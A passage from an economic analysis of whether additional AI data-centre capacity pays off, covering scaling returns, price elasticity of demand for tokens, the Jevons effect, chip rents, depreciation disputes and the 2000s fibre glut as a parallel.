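| 2026, third family | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 960 times |

These figures look better than Ord's million, mostly because the newer formula leaves out the loss that would remain even in a perfect model, which still couldn't predict every next word of a text. The 2026 estimates give no sign that returns have improved since 2022, but they don't prove that returns have worsened either, because they come from different models.

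Some people use "diminishing returns" only for gains smaller than the known power laws predict, as the short note *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* does. By that definition, returns may not be diminishing even if each step costs 8 times as much as the last, but that cost still matters to investors.

Companies also use compute to improve capability through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers can be checked, and inference scaling, in which it does more computing on each question. Ord thinks the gains from both also need exponentially more compute. In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he wrote that reinforcement learning could still grow about tenfold before it used as much compute as ordinary training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He expected appreciable slowing from 2027 and thought that scaling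 would matter about half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020, though he said somebody might find a new way to scale, as has happened before. His forecast is mainly about 2027 onwards, so progress in 2026 can't show whether it is right.

### What a small gain is worth

Customers pay for finished work rather than a lower loss, and a small improvement in accuracy can greatly increase the amount of work an AI finishes. Suppose each job requires an AI agent to get 50 steps right in a row. If it gets each step wrong 5% of the time, it finishes 8% of its jobs. If the error rate falls to 4%, it finishes 13%, about two thirds more.

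Ord accepts that the financial returns to quality could rise fast enough to make up for the poor technical returns. OpenAI has argued that they do, citing two graphs in which its compute and revenue both roughly triple each year. If the compute caused the revenue, each added gigawatt would be worth as much as the one before. In an exchange with readers, Ord doubted that something as messy as revenue would follow compute so exactly, and thought it more likely that growing revenue was paying for the compute. Anthropic's figures support him. If threefold growth in compute alone had caused the company's tenfold yearly growth in revenue, each doubling of compute would have more than quadrupled revenue, compared with a doubling at OpenAI. Something other than compute must have been raising revenue, at least at Anthropic.

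Epoch AI has a better argument for high returns, which doesn't depend on any company's sales. Training a human worker improves only that worker, but a company can train a model once and run as many copies as its chips allow, so better training makes every copy more productive. Epoch AI turns this argument into a formula using two assumptions.

1. Running the same model on twice as much inference compute produces twice as much output.
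2. A company can swap training compute for inference compute. With x times as much training, it can produce the same output from x^c times less inference. Epoch AI's earlier work puts c at about 1, with a lot of uncertainty.

The only formula that satisfies both is output ∝ I × T^c, where I is inference compute and T is training compute. Epoch AI's example has four models, with compute in units of 10^26 calculations and c equal to 1.

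| Model | Training | Inference | Total compute | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

From A to D, total compute doubles and output quadruples, which economists call increasing returns to scale. Output would rise by a factor of 2.8 if c were 0.5, and would only double if training added nothing.

This is compatible with the scaling laws. Doubling the training compute lowers the loss by only a few per cent, but that improvement is as valuable as doubling the inference compute. Without the extra training, the company would need twice the inference compute to match it, for example by sampling many answers and keeping the best.

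Epoch AI says the trade-off has limits. It usually works over a range of a few factors of ten, and for any particular task, more training eventually makes no meaningful difference. Inference also needs at least about one calculation per token, so returns can't increase forever. The formula measures output but leaves out prices, and four times as much output is worth four times as much only if customers will buy it all at the old price.

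### When extra supply lowers the price

Suppose the quantity of AI services that customers buy follows Q ∝ P^(−ε), where P is the price and ε is the price elasticity of demand. To sell more, sellers have to accept a price P ∝ Q^(−1/ε). Revenue is price times quantity, so:

revenue ∝ Q × Q^(−1/ε) = Q^(1−1/ε)

| Price elasticity (ε) | Revenue if output doubles | Revenue if output quadruples | Revenue the industry gains from one more unit, as a share of the average |
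|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.59 times | 2.52 times | 67% |
| 1.5 | 1.26 times | 1.59 times | 33% |
| 1 | 1.00 times | 1.00 times | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.84 times | 0.71 times | −25% |

Below an elasticity of 1, the industry would earn less by selling more. Above 1, revenue rises with output, but more slowly.

The third column applies to Epoch AI's example, where doubling all the compute quadruples output. Revenue more than doubles only if ε is above 2. If ε is 1.5, revenue rises 59%, so returns are increasing in output but diminishing in revenue. In general, revenue grows faster than compute only if ε is greater than 1 + 1/c. Epoch AI's argument therefore holds only if customers respond strongly to lower prices or new uses shift the whole demand curve outward.

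The last column shows how much the industry gains from extra capacity, which is less than the builder gains. Suppose the industry has 50 GW of data centres earning $20 billion a year per gigawatt, and somebody adds one more gigawatt. With an elasticity of 1.5, the price falls by about 1.3%. The new site earns $19.7 billion, but the existing 50 GW lose about $13.1 billion, so the industry gains only $6.6 billion. That is less than the roughly $9.4 billion a year a landlord needs to cover a gigawatt's costs. The builder still makes a good profit, because most of the loss falls on rivals. Many competing builders will therefore add more capacity than a single company that owned all the data centres would. Customers benefit from the lower prices, but investors as a whole gain less from the extra capacity than a forecast based on today's average revenue suggests.

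### How much buyers respond to price

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the elasticity from sales records on the OpenRouter marketplace. Better models cost more and also sell more, so simply comparing prices and sales across models would be misleading. The researchers therefore compared companies that sell the same open model at different prices, since model quality can't explain why one of them sells more.

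The estimates use 32,539 observations, each recording one provider's sales of one model on one day. Comparing all models on a given day gave an elasticity of 0.55. Allowing for differences in quality between models raised it to 1.08. The preferred estimate, which also allows for lasting differences between providers and changes in each model's popularity, was 1.11. Its standard error was 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5. At 1.11, doubling output would raise revenue by only 7%.

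Even that estimate is probably too high for the whole market. When one provider cuts its price, some of its new customers come from other providers of the same model and add nothing to total demand. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper providers automatically. But the estimate covers day-to-day price changes, and a business can take a year to decide to build something on AI. Demirer and colleagues conclude that demand is not very responsive in the short run, but leave open how responsive it is in the long run.

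The best natural experiment came in late July 2026, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80% and that of its mid-range model, Terra, by 20% (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*). An extra half-price offer on OpenRouter brought the total discounts to 90% and 60%. Sol, the third model in the family, stayed at full price until 17 August, so it serves as a comparison. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and use of Terra 5.6-fold, while use of Sol rose only 1.1-fold.

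After allowing for Sol's growth, the elasticity was about 1.1 for Luna and 1.8 for Terra. But many of the buyers were switching from other models. OpenRouter says about three quarters of the market share the two models gained came from other companies, and the rest came from OpenAI's other models. OpenAI's volume nearly doubled while its share of the platform's tokens rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, so the platform's total grew by only about a tenth. Sol, which had no discount, also grew by about a tenth, so the discount may have created hardly any new demand.

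One result supports the more optimistic view. The prices of both models on OpenRouter doubled when the offer ended on 14 August, yet their average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the offer. Only about a third of the customers who had tried the models were still using them, so a few large users must have found work for the models that was worth the higher price. Six days is a short time, but a temporary price cut can evidently help some buyers find lasting uses.

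Ramp, which provides corporate cards and spending software, can see what American businesses spend on AI in total. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, reports that in October the average price per million tokens fell 21% and AI spending rose 1.65%. Businesses must therefore have bought about 29% more tokens, which gives an elasticity of about 1.07. This measure is rougher than the others because demand may have been growing regardless of price, and some of the fall in price came from businesses moving to cheaper models.

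| Evidence | What it compares | Implied elasticity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Providers selling the same open model | 1.1 | Counts switching between sellers |
| OpenRouter, Luna | A 90% discount against no discount | 1.1 | Counts switching between models |
| OpenRouter, Terra | A 60% discount against no discount | 1.8 | Counts switching between models |
| Ramp | October 2026 against September | 1.1 | Demand may have been growing anyway |

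Most of these estimates are close to 1, and their main weaknesses bias them upward. A short-run elasticity of around 1 or a little less therefore seems reasonable for the whole market, though Ramp's and OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all buyers. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, similarly found that overall demand responded little to price because businesses kept paying high prices for critical tasks, although some very cheap models attracted far more use.

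### The Jevons effect

Optimists usually respond to these numbers by citing the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption, because people would find new uses for cheaper power. Economists now use the name for any case in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total use.

Whether greater efficiency raises total computing depends on ε, the price elasticity of demand. Suppose engineers halve the computing needed for each answer, and sellers halve the price. Customers buy 2^ε times as many answers, each needing half the computing, so total computing changes by a factor of 2^(ε−1). At an elasticity of 1.5 it rises 41%, at 1.11 it rises 8%, and at 0.8 it falls 13%. Spending changes by the same factor, so both rise only when the elasticity is above 1.

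Large efficiency gains magnify the difference that elasticity makes. Google says that its Gemini models used 33 times less energy per text prompt in May 2025 than a year earlier, according to S&P Global (2026). If prices had fallen by the same factor, total energy use would have risen nearly sixfold at an elasticity of 1.5, risen by about half at 1.11, and fallen by half at 0.8. S&P Global saw no sign in April that compute use was slowing. It expects efficiency to moderate the growth of power demand but not offset it.

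By June 2026 the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, and spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported from Silicon Data's index. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, called this "Jevons paradox in action". The figures don't show how much of the extra spending the price fall caused, since they cover different periods and people also spent more because the models had become far more useful.

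On 18 November, Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, said the opposite, telling an interviewer that "Jevons paradox broke", according to Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026). Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to 68 cents. Spending on tokens rose 42% in July but only 1.5% in August and September together, even though businesses were using more tokens, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*. Spending rose 8.9% between 23 September and 23 October.

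"Broke" is therefore too strong a word. Flat spending during a price fall means an elasticity of about 1, in line with the other short-run estimates. Glyman said the pattern might not last. The spring's much faster growth probably came from better models and managers encouraging staff to use more tokens. Ramp sells software that helps companies control their spending, so it has some interest in a story about waste, though the fall in prices is easy to check.

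Price cuts matter most to companies that charge by the token. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion of $16.3 billion, came from metered use, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

### Better models and buyers with a minimum standard

Price elasticity measures how demand changes when the same product gets cheaper. A better model is a different product, and it can attract people who would not have used the old one at any price. A law firm might have no use for an AI that misreads one contract in twenty but find one that misreads one in a thousand very useful.

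The economic model in Hao and Merrill's paper is built on this idea. Every buyer has a minimum quality and pays nothing for a model below it. As quality improves, more buyers pass their minimum, and the price that sellers can charge for any given quantity rises with the number who have passed. In their formula the price is:

price = ω × f(quality) − δ × quantity

The first term is the highest price anyone would pay, and it rises with quality. The second term lowers the price as sellers sell more. Suppose the highest price is $10, each extra unit sold lowers the price by $1, and a better model then raises the highest price to $12.

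| | Units sold | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4 | $6 | $24 |
| Old model, selling more | 6 | $4 | $24 |
| Better model, selling the same | 4 | $8 | $32 |
| Better model, selling more | 6 | $6 | $36 |

Selling 50% more with the old model requires a price cut that leaves revenue unchanged. With the better model, sales rise by the same amount without a price cut, so revenue rises by 50%. Extra compute can therefore still have value at an elasticity of 1, as long as some of it goes into improving the models.

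How long this can continue depends on how many buyers are waiting at each higher level of quality. If their number falls quickly as quality rises, the highest price rises only with the logarithm of quality. Each doubling of training compute then adds the same number of dollars to the price but costs twice as much as the last. If equal numbers are waiting at every level, the highest price rises in proportion to quality. Hao and Merrill find that if the price follows the logarithm, AI companies are already spending more on training than would maximise their profits. Current spending makes sense only if the price rises almost in proportion to quality.

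That result depends on strong assumptions. Hao and Merrill treat the AI company as a monopoly. With competition, buyers would keep more of the benefit, which makes heavy spending harder to justify as a profitable investment. Companies may still spend heavily to avoid falling behind. Current spending also fails to maximise profits if training data runs out or chips stop getting cheaper. Ord expects high-quality text to run short.

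Evidence on buyers suggests that many already have models that meet their minimum needs. Demirer and colleagues scored models on an index that combines eight tests of ability. The best models scored above 0.7 in December 2025, but the average token bought for programming came from a model scoring 0.51, and the average token bought for translation came from one scoring 0.32. Nine in ten tokens came from models scoring below about 0.6. They found no unusual rise in total use when major new models were released, except for a coding model from xAI. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly took business from older versions.

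The launch of Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a similar result. It was the best model on the market and cost about twice as much as OpenAI's Sol. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that in its first month, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending. Kharazian told Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, that companies were setting mid-range models as the default for their staff. Glyman explained this with hypothetical IQ scores. If accounting needs an IQ of 120, going from 90 to 115 is worth an enormous amount, but going from 120 to 150 is worth little.

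But buyers with high standards spend much more than the others. According to Ramp, the top models took 69.5% of the money businesses spent on AI in October, up from 67.7%. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price buyers paid per token was roughly flat during 2025, even though the price of any given level of ability was falling fast. Buyers spent the savings on better models. In 2026 they kept more of the savings as lower bills. That shift could reverse if the next models can do valuable work that no current model can, but nobody can measure that demand before the models exist.

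### Chips in place of researchers

The remaining use for an extra gigawatt is research. AI companies use much of their compute to test new training methods and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do researchers' work. The value of more research compute depends on how easily it can replace researchers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra chips are useless without more researchers. Above 1, chips can replace researchers easily enough that a lab could keep increasing its research output with hardly any new staff.

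As an illustration, suppose that chips and researchers matter equally at the start, and that the lab adds chips but hires nobody.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with twice the compute | With 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 times | 35 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

The first three rows are hard to tell apart after one doubling, but the differences are very large after many. For values below 1, research output approaches a ceiling that no amount of compute can raise, and output in the third row has nearly reached that ceiling.

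Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated the figure from AI companies' spending and got two opposite answers. As compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, wages became a smaller part of the companies' research budgets, so the companies were replacing researchers with compute. One estimate was therefore 2.58, which means that compute replaces researchers easily.

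But an experiment on a model near the frontier needs far more compute than it did a few years ago, because frontier models are much larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore also counted how many such experiments a company could afford. The cost of each one had risen faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them, as people do when they can't easily do without something. This estimate was −0.10, with a standard error of at least 0.18, so it is indistinguishable from zero. On this measure, adding researchers, whether human or AI, achieves almost nothing without adding large experiments, and vice versa.

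Which estimate is right depends on how much a lab can learn from small experiments. If a method that works on a small model also works on a large one, raw compute is what matters, and the higher estimate applies. If labs have to test at full size, the lower one applies. Compute remains valuable for research either way, but in the second case that is because it is the bottleneck, and it becomes the bottleneck again each time models grow. An older paper, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), assumed an elasticity of exactly 1 for research in general, roughly the middle of the range.

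*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) looks at what happens when AI systems do AI research. It divides the research into many tasks that are all necessary and can't easily replace one another. AI can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. Greater AI efficiency lets the same chips do more work on the tasks AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the number of tasks that only people can do.

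Suppose a tenth of research tasks can be done only by people, and no task can substitute for another. Even with unlimited compute, a lab can make research at most ten times faster, by moving all its researchers onto those tasks. Beyond that, more chips don't speed it up. But if a better model halves the tasks left to people, the ceiling rises to 20 times. So a lab near its ceiling should use an extra gigawatt to make its models more capable rather than to run more copies of them. The paper leaves out the compute that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate suggests that this compute could be the tighter limit.

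### What more chips can't speed up

Outside AI research, the work left to people, much of which is checking, also limits what extra compute can do. If an employee takes half an hour to check each piece of an agent's work, they can approve 16 pieces in an eight-hour day. Using ten times as much compute to produce more work would only lengthen the queue of pieces waiting to be checked.

How much checking people have to do depends on how reliable agents are over long tasks. Ord uses a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of going wrong in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task would take a person. If an agent can do a 70-minute task half the time, then in this model it can do a one-minute task 99% of the time. A company that needs 99% reliability can therefore hand over only very short tasks without checking them. Ord explains in Tremlett and Ord that Gus Hamilton,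 using the same data, found that the risk falls as a task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of the length of task that agents can do with 99% reliability differ from those of the AI evaluator METR by a factor of 20, so nobody knows this number well.

Ramp tried to measure how much AI work runs without people. Agents that work by themselves also run on Sundays, so the more of them a business uses, the more evenly its AI use should be spread over the week. In late 2025, Sundays accounted for 9.8% of businesses' weekly token use. By the third quarter of 2026 that share had fallen to 6.3%, almost the same as the 6.5% for ordinary card payments, according to Freedom Bunker. Ramp (2026) concludes that people still direct and supervise most AI spending.

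The conclusion is probably right, but the Sunday figures are weaker evidence than they seem. If autonomous agents worked equally on all seven days, Sunday would account for 14.3% of their use. By that reasoning, the 9.8% in late 2025 would mean that about two fifths of AI work was autonomous then, and that almost none was a year later. That seems unlikely, because agents improved so much during that year. More likely, the early heavy users included many start-up programmers who worked at weekends, and ordinary businesses have since become a larger share of users. This measure would also miss agents that work overnight from Monday to Friday and then wait for new instructions.

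Most businesses still spend little on AI. The median company on Ramp's platform spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, while the median among the top 1% of spenders was $10,200, or 625 times as much. That 1% provides about 80% of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, so if all the other companies doubled their spending, the total would rise by only a fifth. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer support's share is growing fastest, from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, but Kharazian expects it to use cheap, fast models.

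The gap could mean that AI spending has enormous room to grow, or that most companies don't need much AI. Kharazian doubts that a medical office or a car dealership will ever spend like a software company. More than half of the businesses on the platform already pay for AI, and he thinks most of the companies that will adopt it already have. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* he argues that further growth will have to come from existing customers using AI more intensively. That usually takes longer than signing up, because a company has to change how its people work.

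Physical work also limits how much extra compute can speed up a project. Suppose it takes three months to design a new drug candidate and nine months to make it and test it on cells and animals. An AI that did the design instantly would shorten the project from twelve months to nine, so the laboratory would finish a third more projects a year. More compute for design would not shorten the project further, though it might help the laboratory choose candidates that are less likely to fail.

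## What signs would show that extra data centres no longer pay?

Because nobody can observe the value of one more gigawatt directly, investors have to infer it from six signs in the chip market: rents, the share of chips in use, revenue per gigawatt, the length of contracts, the age at which owners retire chips, and the kind of work that fills the last machines. All six should change as companies build more, but some change only after the money is spent.

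### From diminishing returns to glut

Rents can rise even while returns diminish if demand grows faster than the stock of chips, as it did for much of 2026. Owners then rent out nearly every chip, including old ones. Customers worry about being left without capacity, so they sign for several years and pay part of the rent in advance. The last machines rented do paid work of modest value, such as running an agent that tidies old code that had caused no complaints.

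At saturation, the rent for a new chip has fallen to its full cost. The machines stay busy, so an investor who watches only occupancy will miss this stage. Customers no longer worry about shortages, so they let leases lapse, ask for the right to leave early, or sublet capacity they don't need. The last machines run jobs worth doing only at a low price, such as summarising an archive overnight in case somebody wants the summary.

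In a glut, chip rents fall towards running cost and some chips sit idle. Tenants who signed at the old rents ask for new terms or abandon their contracts. Owners start switching off the chips that use the most electricity per calculation.

| | Diminishing returns | Saturation | Glut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for a new chip | Above full cost | About equal to full cost | Near running cost |
| Share of chips in use | Nearly all | Still high, with more subletting | Falls visibly |
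| Landlord's revenue per GW a year | Above $9.4bn | About $9.4bn | Towards $1.5bn |
| Contracts | Several years, partly paid in advance | Shorter, or easier to leave | By the hour, with old contracts renegotiated |
| Age at retirement | Six years or more | About as long as the owner planned | Whenever running cost exceeds rent |
| Work on the last machines | Paid work of modest value | Jobs worth doing only at a low price | Anything that covers the electricity |

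Based on Van Nieuwerburgh's construction costs, a landlord needs the $9.4 billion, of which the $1.5 billion goes on running the site. An AI company that also has to pay researchers and sales staff needs about $18.9 billion. It can therefore reach saturation while its landlord still makes money, and the landlord would find out when the lease came up for renewal.

### What a new chip has to earn

A cost of $9.4 billion a year for one gigawatt of IT capacity is $1.07 an hour per kilowatt. Nvidia's current racks need about 2 kW per GPU, so to cover that cost each GPU has to rent for about $2.15 an hour if it is rented all the time, or $2.70 if it is rented 80% of the time.

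Small buyers need to earn much more than that, because they pay more for the same chips. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) gives American prices of $770,000 to $1.2 million for a server with eight B300 chips, or $96,000 to $150,000 a chip. Van Nieuwerburgh's costs imply about $55,000 a chip. The difference probably comes partly from bulk discounts and partly from more expensive memory. At Freedom Bunker's prices, with the same 10% return and six-year life, a B300 has to earn $4.00 to $5.80 an hour at 80% occupancy.

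In late November 2026, a B300 GPU rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States, according to the tracker Liquid Compute, cited by Freedom Bunker. At that price, new chips still covered their cost, but a small operator that had bought at the top price would stop making money if rents fell by another fifth. Large builders charge less but can withstand a larger fall. OpenAI pays Microsoft $14 billion per gigawatt, or about $3.20 per GPU-hour, and that rate could fall by a third before the site stopped covering its full cost.

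### When an owner should switch a chip off

An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI's ratios imply a total of about 1.4 kW at full load, including the chip's share of power for the server, network and average cooling, or 1.7 kW when cooling is at its peak. At 1.5 kW and 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 12.5 cents an hour. Ornn's index put the H100's rental price at $3.19 an hour in November, so electricity was about 4% of the rent.

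Upkeep, staff and other running costs come to roughly one and a half times the cost of electricity, which adds about 20 cents and brings the total to about 32 cents. An owner with one unrented chip saves little more than the electricity by turning it off, so they should take any job that pays more than 12.5 cents. An owner who could close the whole hall should do so if rents stay below 32 cents. The H100's rent would have to fall by 90% to reach that level.

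The table shows the income left after running costs at four electricity prices, first at November's rent and then at a hypothetical rent of 40 cents in a glut.

| Electricity per kWh | Running cost per hour | Left at a rent of $3.19 | Left at a rent of 40 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 27.5 cents | $2.92 | 12.5 cents |
| 8.34 cents | 32.5 cents | $2.87 | 7.5 cents |
| 16.7 cents | 45 cents | $2.74 | −5 cents |
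| 25 cents | 57.5 cents | $2.62 | −17.5 cents |

At November's rent, an owner who pays five times as much for power as another keeps only 10% less. At a rent of 40 cents, the two owners with cheap power stay open and the other two close. Electricity is 7% of the cost of a new site but nearly 40% of the cost of running an old chip. Because the formula for derived demand uses that share, data centres in a glut would respond about five times as strongly to a rise in the price of power as builders do now. A tripling of the power price, which builders in 2026 could ignore, would then determine which sites stayed open.

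Owners would retire old chips sooner as newer ones arrived. If a chip that does three times the work of an H100 rented for 60 cents an hour in a glut, the H100 could earn at most 20 cents an hour. That is less than it costs to run, so owners would switch it off and keep using the newer chip.

Owners scrap old chips early in a glut, but also when they are short of power and want the electricity for better chips. An outsider can tell a glut from a power shortage because the racks stay empty instead of being refilled at once.

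### The fibre glut

Telephone companies went through all of this after 2000. In 2002 they were using only about 3% of their optical fibre. Engineers had learned to send dozens of colours of light down a single strand, each carrying its own data, so the fibre already in use could carry far more than its builders had planned for. By a widely quoted estimate, wholesale prices for long-distance capacity fell roughly 90% in about four years. Most of the fibre was still unused in 2005.

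Shareholders and lenders lost most of the money. Global Crossing, which had built an undersea network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 owing about $12 billion, and a Singaporean company later took 61.5% of it for $250 million. WorldCom's bankruptcy that July was then the largest in American history. The company's managers had hidden losses by recording ordinary running costs as capital spending, which let them spread the costs over many years. Shares in Corning, which supplied the glass fibre, also fell, from over $100 in 2000 to under $2 in 2002.

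The fibre itself was still useful. New owners had bought it for a fraction of what it cost to lay, so they could charge low prices and still make money. Google bought unused strands to link its data centres, and cheap long-distance capacity helped make online video affordable.

Efficiency gains can also add AI computing capacity without new data centres. Satya Nadella said in October that Microsoft had raised the amount of Copilot work its systems could handle by more than 50% in a quarter, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. For that work, this is equivalent to adding half as many chips again. If such gains continue and customers don't find enough extra work to match, companies could end up with too much capacity without ordering another chip.

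The parallel breaks down because fibre lasts much longer than chips. Fibre in the ground stays useful for decades, costs little to leave unused, and can carry more data when new equipment is installed at its ends. A chip falls further behind newer models every year, even when it is switched off. Suppose companies install twice as much computing as customers want at a rent that covers its cost, and then stop building. If demand grows 30% a year, it catches up in about two and a half years, when most of the chips are still useful. If demand grows 10% a year, it takes more than seven years, and by then the chips are obsolete.

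Buildings and grid connections are more like fibre, because new users could take them over after a glut. They make up about a third of the $41 billion that a gigawatt costs. In October Microsoft raised the assumed life of its offices and data centres from 15 to 25 years. ServerNews notes that the average was 11.3 years in a 2024 Uptime Institute study, so Microsoft's figure is optimistic. But a building with a working grid connection would be valuable whenever power is scarce.

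Chips also differ from fibre in their running costs. Sending one more message down a fibre costs almost nothing, so its price could fall almost to zero. Chip rents can't stay below running cost for long, because owners would switch chips off and the supply would shrink. But that running cost is only 32 cents an hour, so this limit would do little to protect an owner who needs $2.70.

### How long do chips keep their value?

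The full cost to a company that rents out data centres depends heavily on how many years its chips keep earning revenue. If they last three years instead of six, the cost per gigawatt rises from $9.4 billion to $14.1 billion a year, and the rent OpenAI pays Microsoft only just covers it.

In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the largest cloud companies of deliberately overstating how long their equipment lasts. Companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected life, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. A $60,000 server reduces annual profit by $20,000 if depreciated over three years, but by only $10,000 if depreciated over six. *Tech Investor Michael Burry Alleges Accounting Irregularities at Hyperscalers* reports that Burry called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era".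 He estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion over three years.

According to National Law Review, the companies steadily lengthened their estimates of how long servers last between 2020 and 2024. In 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers, while Meta lengthened its own again. Nvidia replied to Burry that its customers estimate four to six years because they find the chips useful for that long. Nvidia has a commercial reason to say so, since buyers will pay more for a chip that lasts longer.

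Chip rents have held up better than Burry expected. In October every chip that Ornn tracked rented for more than straight-line depreciation over six years would imply, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. Nvidia's V100, which is nearly ten years old, can still run some mid-sized language models, and *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* reports that the 32-gigabyte version has started to sell at a premium of about $200. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) reports that by August customers who had signed fixed-price contracts two years earlier were paying less than the going rate, so cloud companies could raise the rent on old chips when those contracts ended.

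All this happened during a shortage, so it is weak evidence about chips bought in 2026. Those chips will be six years old in 2032, after several years of new data centre construction.

Burry could also be partly right even if the companies are correct that chips last six years. Suppose a chip runs for six years and its rent falls by 30% a year. It earns 58% of its lifetime rent in the first two years, but a company that spreads the chip's cost evenly over six years will have recorded only 33% of that cost. Profits then look too high early and too low later. While a company keeps doubling its purchases, most of its chips are in their early years, so its overall profits look too high.

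*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026), published on the accounting site The Footnotes Analyst, responds to the $176 billion claim. Cooper is not persuaded that the estimated lives are unreasonable and thinks the accounting rules are a bigger problem. American rules don't require a company to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, even when they wear out at different speeds, as a building's shell and cooling system do. And when a company changes its estimate of an asset's life, it adjusts depreciation only for future years. If the $60,000 server in the earlier example had an original life of four years, the company would have $30,000 left to depreciate after two. Extending the life to six years would spread that $30,000 over four more years at $7,500 a year, compared with $10,000 a year if the company had chosen six years at the start. An investor who uses the $7,500 to estimate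 the cost of replacements will guess too low.

Reported profits are a poor sign of saturation because they depend on accounting choices, which don't change how much cash a site brings in. A company that has reached saturation can keep reporting healthy profits for a year or two, until it has to write down its chips.

### Signals that mislead

Rents also fell in 2025. Carmen Li, who runs the chip rent index publisher Silicon Data, recalls in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that rents came down for every chip that year and people assumed they would keep falling forever. In 2026 there was a shortage. An old chip's rent normally drops when a better chip arrives, even if customers want more computing than ever, so a fall is more worrying when it starts with the newest chips.

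Greater efficiency can also look like falling demand. A company that needs fewer chips for each task may put off buying more even as its customers use AI more. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) notes that chip rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell, and concludes that AI companies' costs increasingly exceed what they can charge. That would follow if each chip still produced the same number of tokens. The H100's rent was up about 35% by October, and the price American businesses paid per token fell 41% between March and September, so a company would need about 2.3 times as many tokens from each chip-hour to keep the same margin. Two quarters of improvement at the rate Nadella described for Copilot would deliver 2.25 times as many. The periods don't match exactly and Copilot may be unusual, but companies could well have kept their margins.

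Phillips also quotes Ramp's Kharazian as saying that the businesses using AI most are slowing their spending fastest. This is harder to dismiss because these customers know best what AI can do for them and provide most of the revenue. If they keep finding cheaper ways to do the same work but find no new work for AI, revenue per gigawatt will fall.

A shortage of credit can stop construction even when every machine is in use. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, has bonds due in 2031 that yield about 18%, according to Waters. If a builder had to earn 18% on everything, a gigawatt would need about $11.9 billion a year instead of $9.4 billion. CoreWeave can sometimes borrow more cheaply. Banks were arranging a $4.5 billion loan to it against its chips and a contract with Meta, which Waters takes as lending on Meta's credit. Other firms have fewer options. Nscale's debt rose from $137 million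 to $5.5 billion in the three months to September, and it says it needs more cash.

Tight credit can push chip rents up or down. Freedom Bunker reports that an expert who spoke to JPMorgan's clients thought rising rents might reflect tighter credit for small AI start-ups as much as strong demand. The reason is presumably that start-ups that can't borrow to buy chips have to rent them. But an owner short of cash might cut its rents to fill its machines quickly.

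A cut in capital spending by a large company would be ambiguous, because the company might only want to stop borrowing. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months, as reported in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had just spent $230.4 billion in a quarter, $31.8 billion more than their businesses generated. PYMNTS also surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies and found that none planned to cut their AI budgets, but that was between May and July, before the slowdown in token spending that Ramp found.

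### What happened in November 2026

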